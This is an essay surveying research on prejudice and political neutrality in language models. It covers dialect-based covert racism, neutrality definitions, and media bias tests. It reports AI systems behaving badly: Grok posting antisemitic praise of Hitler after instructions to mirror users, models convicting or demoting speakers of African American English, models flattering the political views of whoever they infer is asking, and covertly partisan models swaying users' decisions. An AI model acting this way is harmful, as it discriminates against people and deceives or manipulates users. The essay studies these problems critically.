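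In *Role play with large language models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) suggest thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. They illustrate this with twenty questions. A human player chooses an object at the start, but a chatbot can answer the questions without having chosen one, and then name an object that fits its answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits. On this account, if a model continues a political pamphlet, the opinions in the text belong to a character, not to the model.

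This description suits a base model well, but it is a weaker defence of an assistant, because developers train an assistant to play much the same character with everybody. If that character consistently tells shop owners that mothers are unreliable, it makes little practical difference whether the model holds the view or plays somebody who does. Shanahan and colleagues make a similar point about fraud: a user who has sent real money to a swindler would get little comfort from learning that the model was only playing a role.

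Other philosophers ask whether a machine can assert something. Assertion may not require belief, since people who lie assert things they don't believe. In *AI Assertion*, Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn set two conditions. The machine's outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it when it gets things wrong. Base models fail the first condition, because their function is to continue text. Models trained to be correct may meet it, but Butlin and Viebahn think they fail the second. A person who makes false claims loses other people's trust and may mind losing it. Users can stop trusting a chatbot too, but it is hard to see how this penalises the chatbot.

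If that is right, the third premise is true of the model, but someone else may still have asserted something. When a station loudspeaker announces that the 9.15 is cancelled, the railway company makes the assertion, not the loudspeaker, and passengers will blame the company if the train leaves on time. Butlin and Viebahn allow for such cases, in which a person makes an assertion through a machine.

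A chatbot differs from the loudspeaker because nobody at the company chose the sentence. The developer of the shop owner's assistant may never have thought about mothers at work and may be appalled by the answer, so it would be unfair to say that she holds the view. But she has offered the assistant as a source of answers, and a company that invites people to rely on its answers is responsible for them in general, even if it did not foresee each one. A warning that the assistant makes mistakes reduces this responsibility but does not remove it. If she learns about the answer and leaves it unchanged, it becomes much harder to deny that she endorses it.

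Bender and colleagues also ask whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. They warn that its text can enter a conversation with nobody accountable for it. The third premise can encourage this because the developer can say that the model only repeats what people write, but those people never addressed the shop owner.

This excuse is even weaker for the hiring company, because the company acts on the view about mothers every time it uses the scores, even if none of its managers holds that view.

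### Praise in words, penalties in decisions

A model's decisions can imply the opposite of what its output states. Resnik cited *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) to show that direct questions can miss a prejudice. The researchers tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, all since superseded. They adapted an experiment from linguistics in which people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers.

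The researchers put tweets written in African American English or standard American English into prompts such as "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability the models gave to various adjectives as the next word. The prompts never mentioned race. The tweets included 2,019 pairs with the same meaning, such as one that began "I be so happy when I wake up" and another that began "I am so happy when I wake up".

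For the matched pairs, the association between an adjective *x* and African American English is the average of a logarithm:

q(x) = (1/n) Σ log [P(x | aᵢ) / P(x | sᵢ)]

Here aᵢ and sᵢ are the two versions of the *i*-th tweet, and *n* is the number of pairs. If "lazy" has a probability of 2% after the African American version and 1% after the other, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69. A score of zero means the dialect makes no difference on average.

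The adjectives came from American studies that had asked people since 1933 to choose words describing ethnic groups. GPT-2 and two other families of models associated African American English most strongly with words including "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", three of the five words people chose most often for African Americans in 1933 and 1951. The results were much more favourable when the researchers asked about African Americans openly. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the leading words were all positive in the open test and all negative in the dialect test.

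When Hofmann and colleagues then asked the models to make decisions about speakers, the models tended to match speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard, and speakers of standard English with jobs such as professor or economist. In imaginary trials where the defendant's tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1% of those who wrote in standard English. When the prompt stated that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. These figures show that a change of dialect alone can shift a model's decision, though they don't predict real sentences, because no court would try anyone this way.

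Training on human feedback, the method that turned GPT-3 into GPT-3.5, improved only the open answers. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the words rose from 0.22 to 1.05 in the open test. In the dialect test it rose only from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could be due to chance. Larger models also showed less open prejudice than smaller ones, but more prejudice against the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues think this is because developers know about open racism and train against it, while the usual feedback data contain no examples that teach a model to treat the two dialects alike.

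They also report that the models' hidden stereotypes were more negative than any that researchers had recorded in people. The two results are not directly comparable, because the people in the earlier studies were describing a group that the question named, and some may have held back, whereas the models were responding to a dialect. People may be just as harsh when they respond to speech alone.

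There is good evidence that people respond to a speaker's dialect. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) describes an American experiment in which one man telephoned the same landlords in three dialects. In mainly white areas, he got far fewer appointments when he used African American or Chicano English. A defender of copying could say that the models have learned a real pattern of human behaviour, and a linguist might use them to study it. But a landlord who screens tenants with such a model repeats the behaviour, and the tenants he turns away are denied a home whether or not the model holds any view about them.

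This case is also hard for Deery and Bailey's proposal to control outputs. A filter can catch an insult, but it would miss "convicted" and "cook" because they are ordinary words. Someone has to run the same case in both dialects to find the difference. Removing any mention of race from the application would not help either, because the applicant's own sentences still signal it.

### Later tests

Two later experiments found the same prejudice in other models. Abdullah and Orji tested ten models with public parameters, using 260 sentences in four kinds of English and asking about people as tenants, neighbours and roommates. All ten models associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with worse qualities than standard American English, and Pidgin usually had the worst associations. Standard Nigerian English did better than the American standard when the question was about tenants,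 but worse as the relationship became closer. The two Nigerian varieties share a nationality but the standard one has more prestige, so the models seem to respond to a dialect's status as well as to who speaks it. However, a language model wrote the Nigerian versions, which may differ from what Nigerians would write even though two native speakers checked them.

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4 rate each tweet in the 2,019 pairs from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. When the models rated the tweets one at a time, most of the gaps between paired tweets were small or moderate. The largest were for traits such as being articulate, where the average gap was about 0.6 to 0.7 of the standard deviation of the gaps. There was almost no gap for determination.

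The gaps mostly grew when the models saw both versions together, as they might when ranking candidates. For DeepSeek-V3 the average effect rose by about half, though some versions of Llama did not show a consistent increase. Naming the dialects in the side-by-side test widened the gaps further for DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT-4 model. Hofmann and colleagues found that results improved when the test was explicit, but their test named a race rather than a dialect. Developers may have trained models to speak well of African Americans without training them to respect African American English.

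Kondapally and colleagues also tried to correct Llama by training it to give both versions of a tweet the score it had given the standard one. This narrowed some gaps and widened others, and the results were less reliable when the model saw the tweets side by side. The choice of target also matters, because the training treats the standard version's score as the right one, and linguists quoted in *Rejected Dialects* (2025) object that Americans treat the speech of white people as the neutral form. Kondapally and colleagues say they chose this target only because the models judged the standard version less harshly.

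Writing in a dialect doesn't always lead to worse treatment. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) found that two models refused fewer requests when the user wrote in African American English or Singlish, the English of Singapore, than when the user stated an identity in standard English. The answers to the dialect prompts were also less cautious, with more negative content on subjects such as politics and religion.

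### Grok and the instruction to mirror

Hofmann and colleagues studied views that never appeared in the models' open answers. In July 2025, by contrast, Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, publicly posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler under its own name.

xAI apologised a few days later and gave an explanation. It blamed an update to the code that fed instructions to Grok, which had been live for about 16 hours, and said that the underlying language model was not the cause. The code had brought back old instructions. They told Grok to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging, and not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. According to xAI, Grok had consequently followed the earlier posts in a thread, including extremist ones, when it should have answered responsibly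 or refused.

An instruction to mirror users contains no opinion and applies equally to polite and hateful users, so it can look neutral. Microsoft's Tay had copied its users in a similar way nine years earlier. But many of the people who came across Grok's posts had written nothing in the thread, and what may have begun as a reflection of one user's views reached them as a statement from Grok.

xAI's account is the company's own, and it doesn't show how much each instruction contributed. The one about political correctness was not an instruction to mirror anybody, since it encouraged offence in one direction. Nor can the instructions be the whole cause, because the model had to be capable of writing such posts.

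xAI was responsible for the posts even if nobody there agreed with them, and it accepted this by apologising and removing the code. It had told Grok to adopt the tone of whoever was speaking and let it publish the results unchecked. Grok could instead have reflected the same threads by reporting that several users in them admired Hitler.

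## Neutrality on contested political questions

Several large developers now train their assistants to be politically neutral. They have therefore given up the first premise of the argument from copying, because they no longer leave the models to reproduce whatever people write. They need a target to train towards, and people disagree about what it should be.

### Eight approximations

Fisher and colleagues think strict neutrality is impossible and propose eight ways to approximate it. They rate each one for usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and the control it gives users, and find that none does well on all five.

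Four of the techniques apply to a single answer. Suppose a user asks whether the state should tax inheritances more heavily. The assistant can refuse to answer, which is clear and favours neither side, but doesn't help the user. Refusal can also do harm if it keeps members of a minority from learning their rights. It is biased if the assistant refuses one side's requests more often than the other's.

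With avoidance, the assistant says something related, such as what the current tax rate is. Fisher and colleagues point out that stating only the current rate can look like endorsing it. Reasonable pluralism means presenting every reasonable view, which gives the user the most information. But it makes answers long, can make weak claims look as good as strong ones, and requires somebody to decide which views are reasonable. Output transparency lets the assistant take a side as long as it labels the answer as one-sided.

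Three more techniques concern a system's behaviour over many answers. The first, uniform neutrality, has a short definition:

M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L)

Here *x* is the question, and K and L are two sets of information about the person asking. A Republican in Texas and a Democrat in Vermont should get roughly the same answer. This technique gets the best ratings of the eight and falls short only on user control. But a model that told everyone to vote for the same party would satisfy the formula. Fisher and colleagues also want the system to treat comparable subjects alike, for example by expressing similar sentiments about Trump and Obama. This requires someone to decide which subjects are comparable.

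Reflective neutrality is the opposite of uniform neutrality. The system adopts each user's own leaning, much as a therapist repeats a patient's thoughts back to them. This suits users who want it, but it may entrench what they already believe. An assistant can't be both uniform and reflective, so its developer has to choose. System transparency only requires developers to publish what they know about a model's leanings. Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label", with separate versions for different countries.

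The last technique, neutrality through diversity, applies to all the systems on the market together. If they lean in different directions, users can choose among them as they do among newspapers. The formal condition is that the variance of the systems' answers exceeds some threshold. A market with models ranging from the far left to the centre could meet that condition without any conservative models. Fisher and colleagues didn't think the market was politically diverse when they wrote, because most models leaned liberal.

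The researchers also tested which of the single-answer techniques GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek's R1 used. All four models are now old. The researchers decided in advance that a model should give several views on questions of political opinion, refuse harmful requests, and directly answer questions about voting procedures or universal human rights. GPT-4o gave several views on 99.3% of the political opinion questions. R1 took a side without saying so on about 21% of them, and Llama did so on about 8%.

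Claude gave several views on 68.8% of the questions about universal rights and avoided another 16.7%. The researchers counted both as departures from the right response, though they call their choice of responses subjective. They treated universal rights as settled and inheritance tax as open, and a model that separates settled from open questions differently will score badly on their test. GPT-4o sorted the answers, including its own, and a human check of a small sample found 75% agreement.

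### Maximum equal approval

Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, looks for a definition that a survey could test. He first rejects the idea that a neutral assistant should never change anyone's mind, because people sometimes have good reasons to change their minds. A developer could train a model until conversations with it no longer affected how people intended to vote, but that model would argue against those reasons, hide them or lie about them. Stray describes a 2024 experiment in which conversations with several models moved voting intentions towards Joe Biden by up to two percentage points. In his view, whether that was bias depends on how the models persuaded people.

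His own proposal is maximum equal approval. Under this standard, an answer to a controversial question is neutral if the same percentage of people on each side would say it fairly includes their view, and that percentage is as high as possible.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, state this formally. Let s₁(y) and s₂(y) be the two sides' approval of an answer *y*. The first step is to discard any answer if another one pleases one side more without pleasing the other side less. The answers that are left form the Pareto frontier, *P*. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap:

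y* = arg min |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|, for y in P

Suppose the residents of a town are arguing about banning cars from its centre. A survey asks 100 supporters and 100 opponents of the ban about five possible answers.

| Answer | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for the ban | 80 | 35 | 45 |
| Leans towards the ban | 72 | 58 | 14 |
| Gives the best case for each side | 66 | 65 | 1 |
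| Argues against the ban | 30 | 78 | 48 |
| Refuses to answer | 40 | 40 | 0 |

The refusal has no gap, but the rule discards it because the answer that presents both cases pleases more people on each side. Of the other four answers, that one has the smallest gap, so it counts as neutral.

The rule can also make an odd choice. Suppose the town had only two answers, one approved by 50 supporters and 50 opponents, and the other by 80 supporters and 49 opponents. Both would be on the frontier, and the rule would pick the first, losing the approval of 30 supporters to gain that of one opponent.

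Stray and colleagues tested the definition on 20 divisive policy issues with 7,434 Americans. They took questions from Reddit posts, some neutral and some heavily partisan, and collected ordinary answers from five models. They also had GPT-5.4 write one answer for each side and a balanced answer that gave each side a short paragraph. Participants stated their own position on an issue, read an answer without knowing which model wrote it, and rated how much they approved of it. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

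The balanced answers averaged 0.68 approval on the conservative side of the issues and 0.69 on the liberal side. They were the best available under the definition on 60% of the issues. Answers that argued only for the participant's own side scored about 0.75, so balance reduced approval surprisingly little. GPT-5.4's ordinary answers scored 0.60 with conservatives and 0.72 with liberals, the widest gap of the five models. Instructing it to write a paragraph for each side almost removed that gap.

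Grok 4.1 was even-handed, scoring 0.60 and 0.61, but it was not neutral by this definition because it reached the frontier on only one issue in 20. On the rest, another answer pleased one side more without pleasing the other less.

### Who counts as a side

Stray and colleagues define the sides of each issue by a standard survey question, such as whether abortion should be legal. Someone who would allow abortion only in the first 12 weeks may therefore be on the same side as someone who would allow it at any time. The method can handle more than two sides, but a researcher has to decide how many there are.

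Each side counts equally, whatever its size, so if 95% of people held one view and 5% the other, a neutral answer would still need equal approval from both. Stray and colleagues mention that approval could instead be proportional to each side's numbers, which would make neutrality depend on how popular a view is. They avoid extreme cases by choosing the issues that most divide Americans, and they leave out purely factual disputes, such as whether the climate is changing. These choices are sensible, but they can't be derived from an approval survey. Few people would want an answer about women's right to vote that opponents of that right approved of as much as everyone else did.

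People also differ in how willing they are to approve of a balanced answer. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for one on their own side, and on moving police funds to social services, liberals' approval was 14% lower. The researchers attribute such losses to people who disapproved of including the other side at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers that there "are not two sides of this coin". If one side dislikes balanced answers more than the other does, the answer that both approve of equally, which the definition treats as neutral, will be closer to that side's own view.

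Like Raz's definition of neutrality, maximum equal approval requires an equal effect, but the effect is on people's opinion of the answer. An answer that both sides like equally could still win more converts for one of them.

### What governments and companies ask for

In July 2025, President Trump signed an order on "woke AI" that, according to Stray and colleagues, requires AI from government contractors to be "ideologically neutral". The order followed complaints from Republican politicians that chatbots were biased. Democrats fear such rules could tilt the systems to the right, according to *Nagy chatbot-teszt*, a report in the Hungarian business daily Világgazdaság.

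The order requires neutrality of aim, meaning that developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers. If a model leaned left only because its training text did, its developer could comply even though most of the answers were one-sided. A developer who corrected the lean would be acting deliberately, and might have to explain why her correction was not a partisan judgement.

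The companies describe their aims in terms closer to Patten's neutrality of treatment. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* quotes a Google spokeswoman saying that Gemini gives "balanced responses that don't favor any political ideology". An Anthropic spokesman said the company trains Claude to "treat different political viewpoints equally" and tests for bias before every launch.

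OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have all published evaluations of political bias. Stray and colleagues object that these evaluations consider only the American division between liberals and conservatives, do not ask people to judge the answers, and do not rigorously define "balance", "bias" or "neutral". A model that passes its developer's evaluation can therefore fail someone else's.

Grok's developer, xAI, seems to have a different aim. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) quotes the researcher Moa Johansson as saying that Elon Musk has stated he wants Grok to be more in line with his own political views. A developer who trains a model for that purpose isn't even aiming for neutrality, though users who know this can take it into account.

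### The Washington Post's test

In June 2026, the *Washington Post* put more than two dozen political questions to several models. According to Világgazdaság, the *Post* switched off personalisation and asked for 30-word answers. Journalists then judged whether each answer gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The table combines the percentages from Mediaite and Business Today with the model versions from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

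| Model | Left only | Right only | Both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 0% | 93% |

These percentages are consistent with a set of 30 questions, in which case each answer is worth more than three points and GPT-5.5's 3% is a single answer. The differences between GPT-5.5 and Gemini are far too large for this to matter, but a few different questions could change the ranking of Claude and Grok.

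That ranking also depends on how one adds up the answers. Gemini and Grok both give left-only answers more often than right-only ones, by the same seven points, so over many questions both lean only slightly to the left. But somebody who asks a single question will almost always get both sides from Gemini, while Grok will give only one side nearly three times out of four.

The word limit probably affected the results too. Gemini's answers show that 30 words are enough to mention both sides, but a model that would normally discuss the objections in its third paragraph has to drop either the objections or some of its main argument. Models may therefore behave differently in a normal conversation.

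A high score for balance is not always a good sign. Világgazdaság reports that Gemini gave arguments for both sides even on subjects where other models offered none in favour. It mentions military expansion to gain territory as a subject where most answers offered no arguments in favour. A reader who thinks wars of conquest have no reasonable defenders may prefer the models that scored lower for balance.

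The *Post* adapted its method from political scientists at Stanford and Dartmouth, who had more than 10,000 Americans, rather than journalists, rate the slant of 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that the raters saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the questions. The results of the two tests broadly agree, which makes it less likely that the *Post*'s result came only from its journalists' judgement.

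### Swedish issues before an election

A much larger test gave different results. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) studied six models before the Swedish election of September 2026. They combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches, policy briefs and social-media captions. Most of the proposals came from online questionnaires that match voters with parties. Each prompt had a neutral, a positive and a negative version, and the models wrote 148,302 texts in Swedish.

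Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored each text from 2, for one that only supported the proposal, to −2, for one that only opposed it. A model's position on a proposal is its average score on the neutral prompts, leaving out refusals. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, Grok 4.3 wrote 11 texts that scored 2, one that scored 1, 25 that scored 0, 17 that scored −1 and 20 that scored −2. Its position was

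(22 + 1 − 17 − 40) / 74 ≈ −0.46

The other five models averaged 0.83. Grok also differed on migration and crime. For example, it supported requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants (1.22), while the others averaged about zero.

The OpenAI model, which had been the most one-sided in the *Post*'s test, was the most balanced here. On 77 of the 107 proposals, at least half of its texts were neutral or mixed. Most of Grok's texts were purely supportive on 50 proposals, and most of DeepSeek's were on 38. The two studies may have used different versions of the OpenAI model, and the Swedish texts could run to several hundred words, so it is unclear which difference mattered most.

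No model mostly opposed any of the 107 proposals. The wording of the prompts may explain this. The paper's example of a neutral prompt asks for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which invites support. On average, the five models other than Grok supported both introducing a third legal gender and repealing the Gender Recognition Act. Few people with settled views on gender would support both, but a writing assistant that argues for whatever the prompt mentions would. The models argued against a proposal in at least 97% of cases when the prompt called it a bad idea, and for it in 83% to 93% when the prompt called it a good idea.

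Bruinsma and colleagues compared six models with Sweden's eight parliamentary parties by averaging the distance between their positions on 97 proposals. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, at distances of 1.45 to 1.52, although Grok was almost equally close to the conservative Moderates. No model was closer to one party than to another by a statistically significant amount once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. According to Chalmers University of Technology, the models usually fell in the middle of Swedish politics.

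The measure is biased towards moderate parties. Each party's position on a proposal is −2, −1, 1 or 2, and never 0. Suppose one party scores 1 and −1 on two proposals and another scores 2 and −2. A model that writes perfectly balanced texts scores 0 on both proposals, which puts it at a distance of 1 from the first party and 2 from the second. It therefore looks closer to the first party, even though its texts favour neither.

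The political centre also varies between countries. Bruinsma and colleagues note that all the models in a similar American study were closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. They suggest the difference reflects Sweden's more left-leaning politics, with higher taxes and a larger welfare state. A text supporting generous public healthcare could count as left-wing in the United States but ordinary in Sweden. The researchers had also not finished checking the classifier against human judgements when they published these results.

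University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reaches a harsher conclusion using a different method. Danish researchers asked chatbots to take positions on statements from Danish candidate tests, and concluded that the chatbots are biased and unsuitable for political advice. Because such a questionnaire calls for a position, it leaves less room for a balanced answer than a writing task does.

### Descriptions of political figures

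A model can also show a leaning without discussing any policy. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), a preprint of research later published in *npj Artificial Intelligence*, examines how models describe well-known people. Flash.gr's *Το ChatGPT και τα άλλα chatbots δεν είναι αμερόληπτα*, a Greek news report on the journal article, explains the method. The researchers asked 19 models from the United States, China, Europe and the United Arab Emirates to describe 3,991 political figures born after 1850. Each model then rated on a five-point scale how favourable its own description was. The researchers repeated this in all six official languages of the United Nations.

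Western models tended to be more positive about people associated with human rights and liberal values. Chinese models favoured people associated with state stability and were more critical of dissidents. Models from the same country also differed, with Grok closer to conservative nationalism and Gemini closer to progressive and environmental values. The same model could also portray the same person differently in another language.

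This method has no neutral point. If one model describes a dissident warmly and another coldly, the figures show that they differ, but not which of them is biased or whether both are. The researchers acknowledge that their results don't make one model right and another wrong. They recommend transparency and competition between models, and worry about regulations that would require models to be "unbiased". The title also claims more than the comparison can establish. A Chinese model may differ from an American one because its developers wanted it to, or because it learned from more Chinese text. The models included GPT-4 and others of its generation, so the results are out of date as a description of current products.

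### Who the model thinks is asking

Most of these tests assume that a model has one political position, which the right questions will reveal. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) challenge this assumption in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*. They gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two political questionnaires and 1,540 opinion-poll questions. For each poll question, they checked whether the model's answer was closer to those of Democrats or Republicans, using the same kind of distance as Santurkar and colleagues.

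All six models leaned left when the prompt did not mention who was asking. They were closer to Democrats on 70% to 77% of the 500 poll questions that divided the parties most. When Törnberg and Schimmel added a sentence in which the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican who wanted the model's view, the range fell to between 14% and 43%. It rose to between 85% and 93% when the person claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

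They suggest that models adapt their answers to the person they infer is asking, and that the usual test prompt already implies someone on the left. When they asked the models to describe the likely questioner, 94% of the answers mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic. The models also predicted that this person wanted to hear the Democratic answer 75% of the time.

Törnberg and Schimmel do not dismiss the lean as an artefact, since an ordinary user who gives no political clues would meet it too. Their explanation is less certain than the effect. They acknowledge that a model's description of the person asking may not be what determines its answer. The models may also have treated "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request for a conservative's view. Either way, the models fail the test of uniform neutrality, because their answer to the same question depends on who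 asks it.

An assistant that adapts in this way comes close to reflective neutrality, even if nobody designed it to. A conservative who mentions her politics may find the assistant agreeable and conclude that it isn't biased, while a researcher who tests the same assistant reports that it leans left.

### What the tests say about copying

All the models in these tests had been post-trained, so their leanings do not show what pure copying would produce. Bruinsma and colleagues similarly argue that findings of political bias in earlier studies may reflect safety policies, system instructions, the make-up of the training text or post-training. Santurkar and colleagues had already found that, among much older models, base models leaned differently from post-trained ones.

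GPT-5.5's left-leaning answers are therefore weak evidence that web text leans left, and Gemini's balanced answers are no evidence that copying produces balance. Ceren Budak, a University of Michigan researcher quoted in Világgazdaság, thinks these systems' training data reflect the values of Western, educated and industrialised societies. That may well be true, but testing it would require base models and a record of their training data.

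Some results suggest deliberate steering. In the *Post*'s test, Grok gave left-leaning answers on many subjects but took an exclusively right-leaning position on transgender rights. The Decoder notes that this matches Musk's public stance and suspects that somebody intervened. Grok's answers alone can't prove this, and its position on transgender rights was not an isolated exception, since about a third of its answers gave only right-leaning arguments.

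### Effects on users

A political lean matters more if it changes what users think or do. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats. Each talked to a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that had hidden instructions to be liberal or conservative, or had no such instructions. None of the participants knew the model might be biased.

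In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They proposed a budget, discussed it briefly with the model and then made a final decision. On average, Democrats who talked to the conservative model cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal model raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6. Both groups moved away from their own party's usual priorities.

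The other task concerned opinions on little-known subjects, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end than a standard marriage. Democrats who discussed a conservative-backed subject with the conservative model moved towards it significantly more than those who talked to the neutral model. The liberal model moved both Democrats and Republicans in the opposite direction. Republicans who talked to the conservative model showed no significant extra shift, possibly because many already agreed with it.

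Only 54% of the people who talked to a biased model recognised that it was biased, and those who did were influenced about as much as those who did not. This is a problem for output transparency, which relies on a label to protect users. Fisher and colleagues caution that their study may have been too small to detect a modest benefit from noticing the bias, and they measured opinions only straight after the conversation. They had also told the models to be partisan, so an ordinary assistant's lean could have a much smaller effect.

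The neutral model refused to take a position on 76% of the statements in a standard political questionnaire, but it influenced people too. On subjects that liberals usually support, such as the Lacey Act, an American wildlife law from 1900, it moved both Democrats and Republicans in the liberal direction. Most participants began by asking what the subject was, and learning that the act bans trade in illegally caught animals may have been enough to make them like it. On Stray's view, a change of mind for that kind of reason is not evidence of bias, even though it helps one side.
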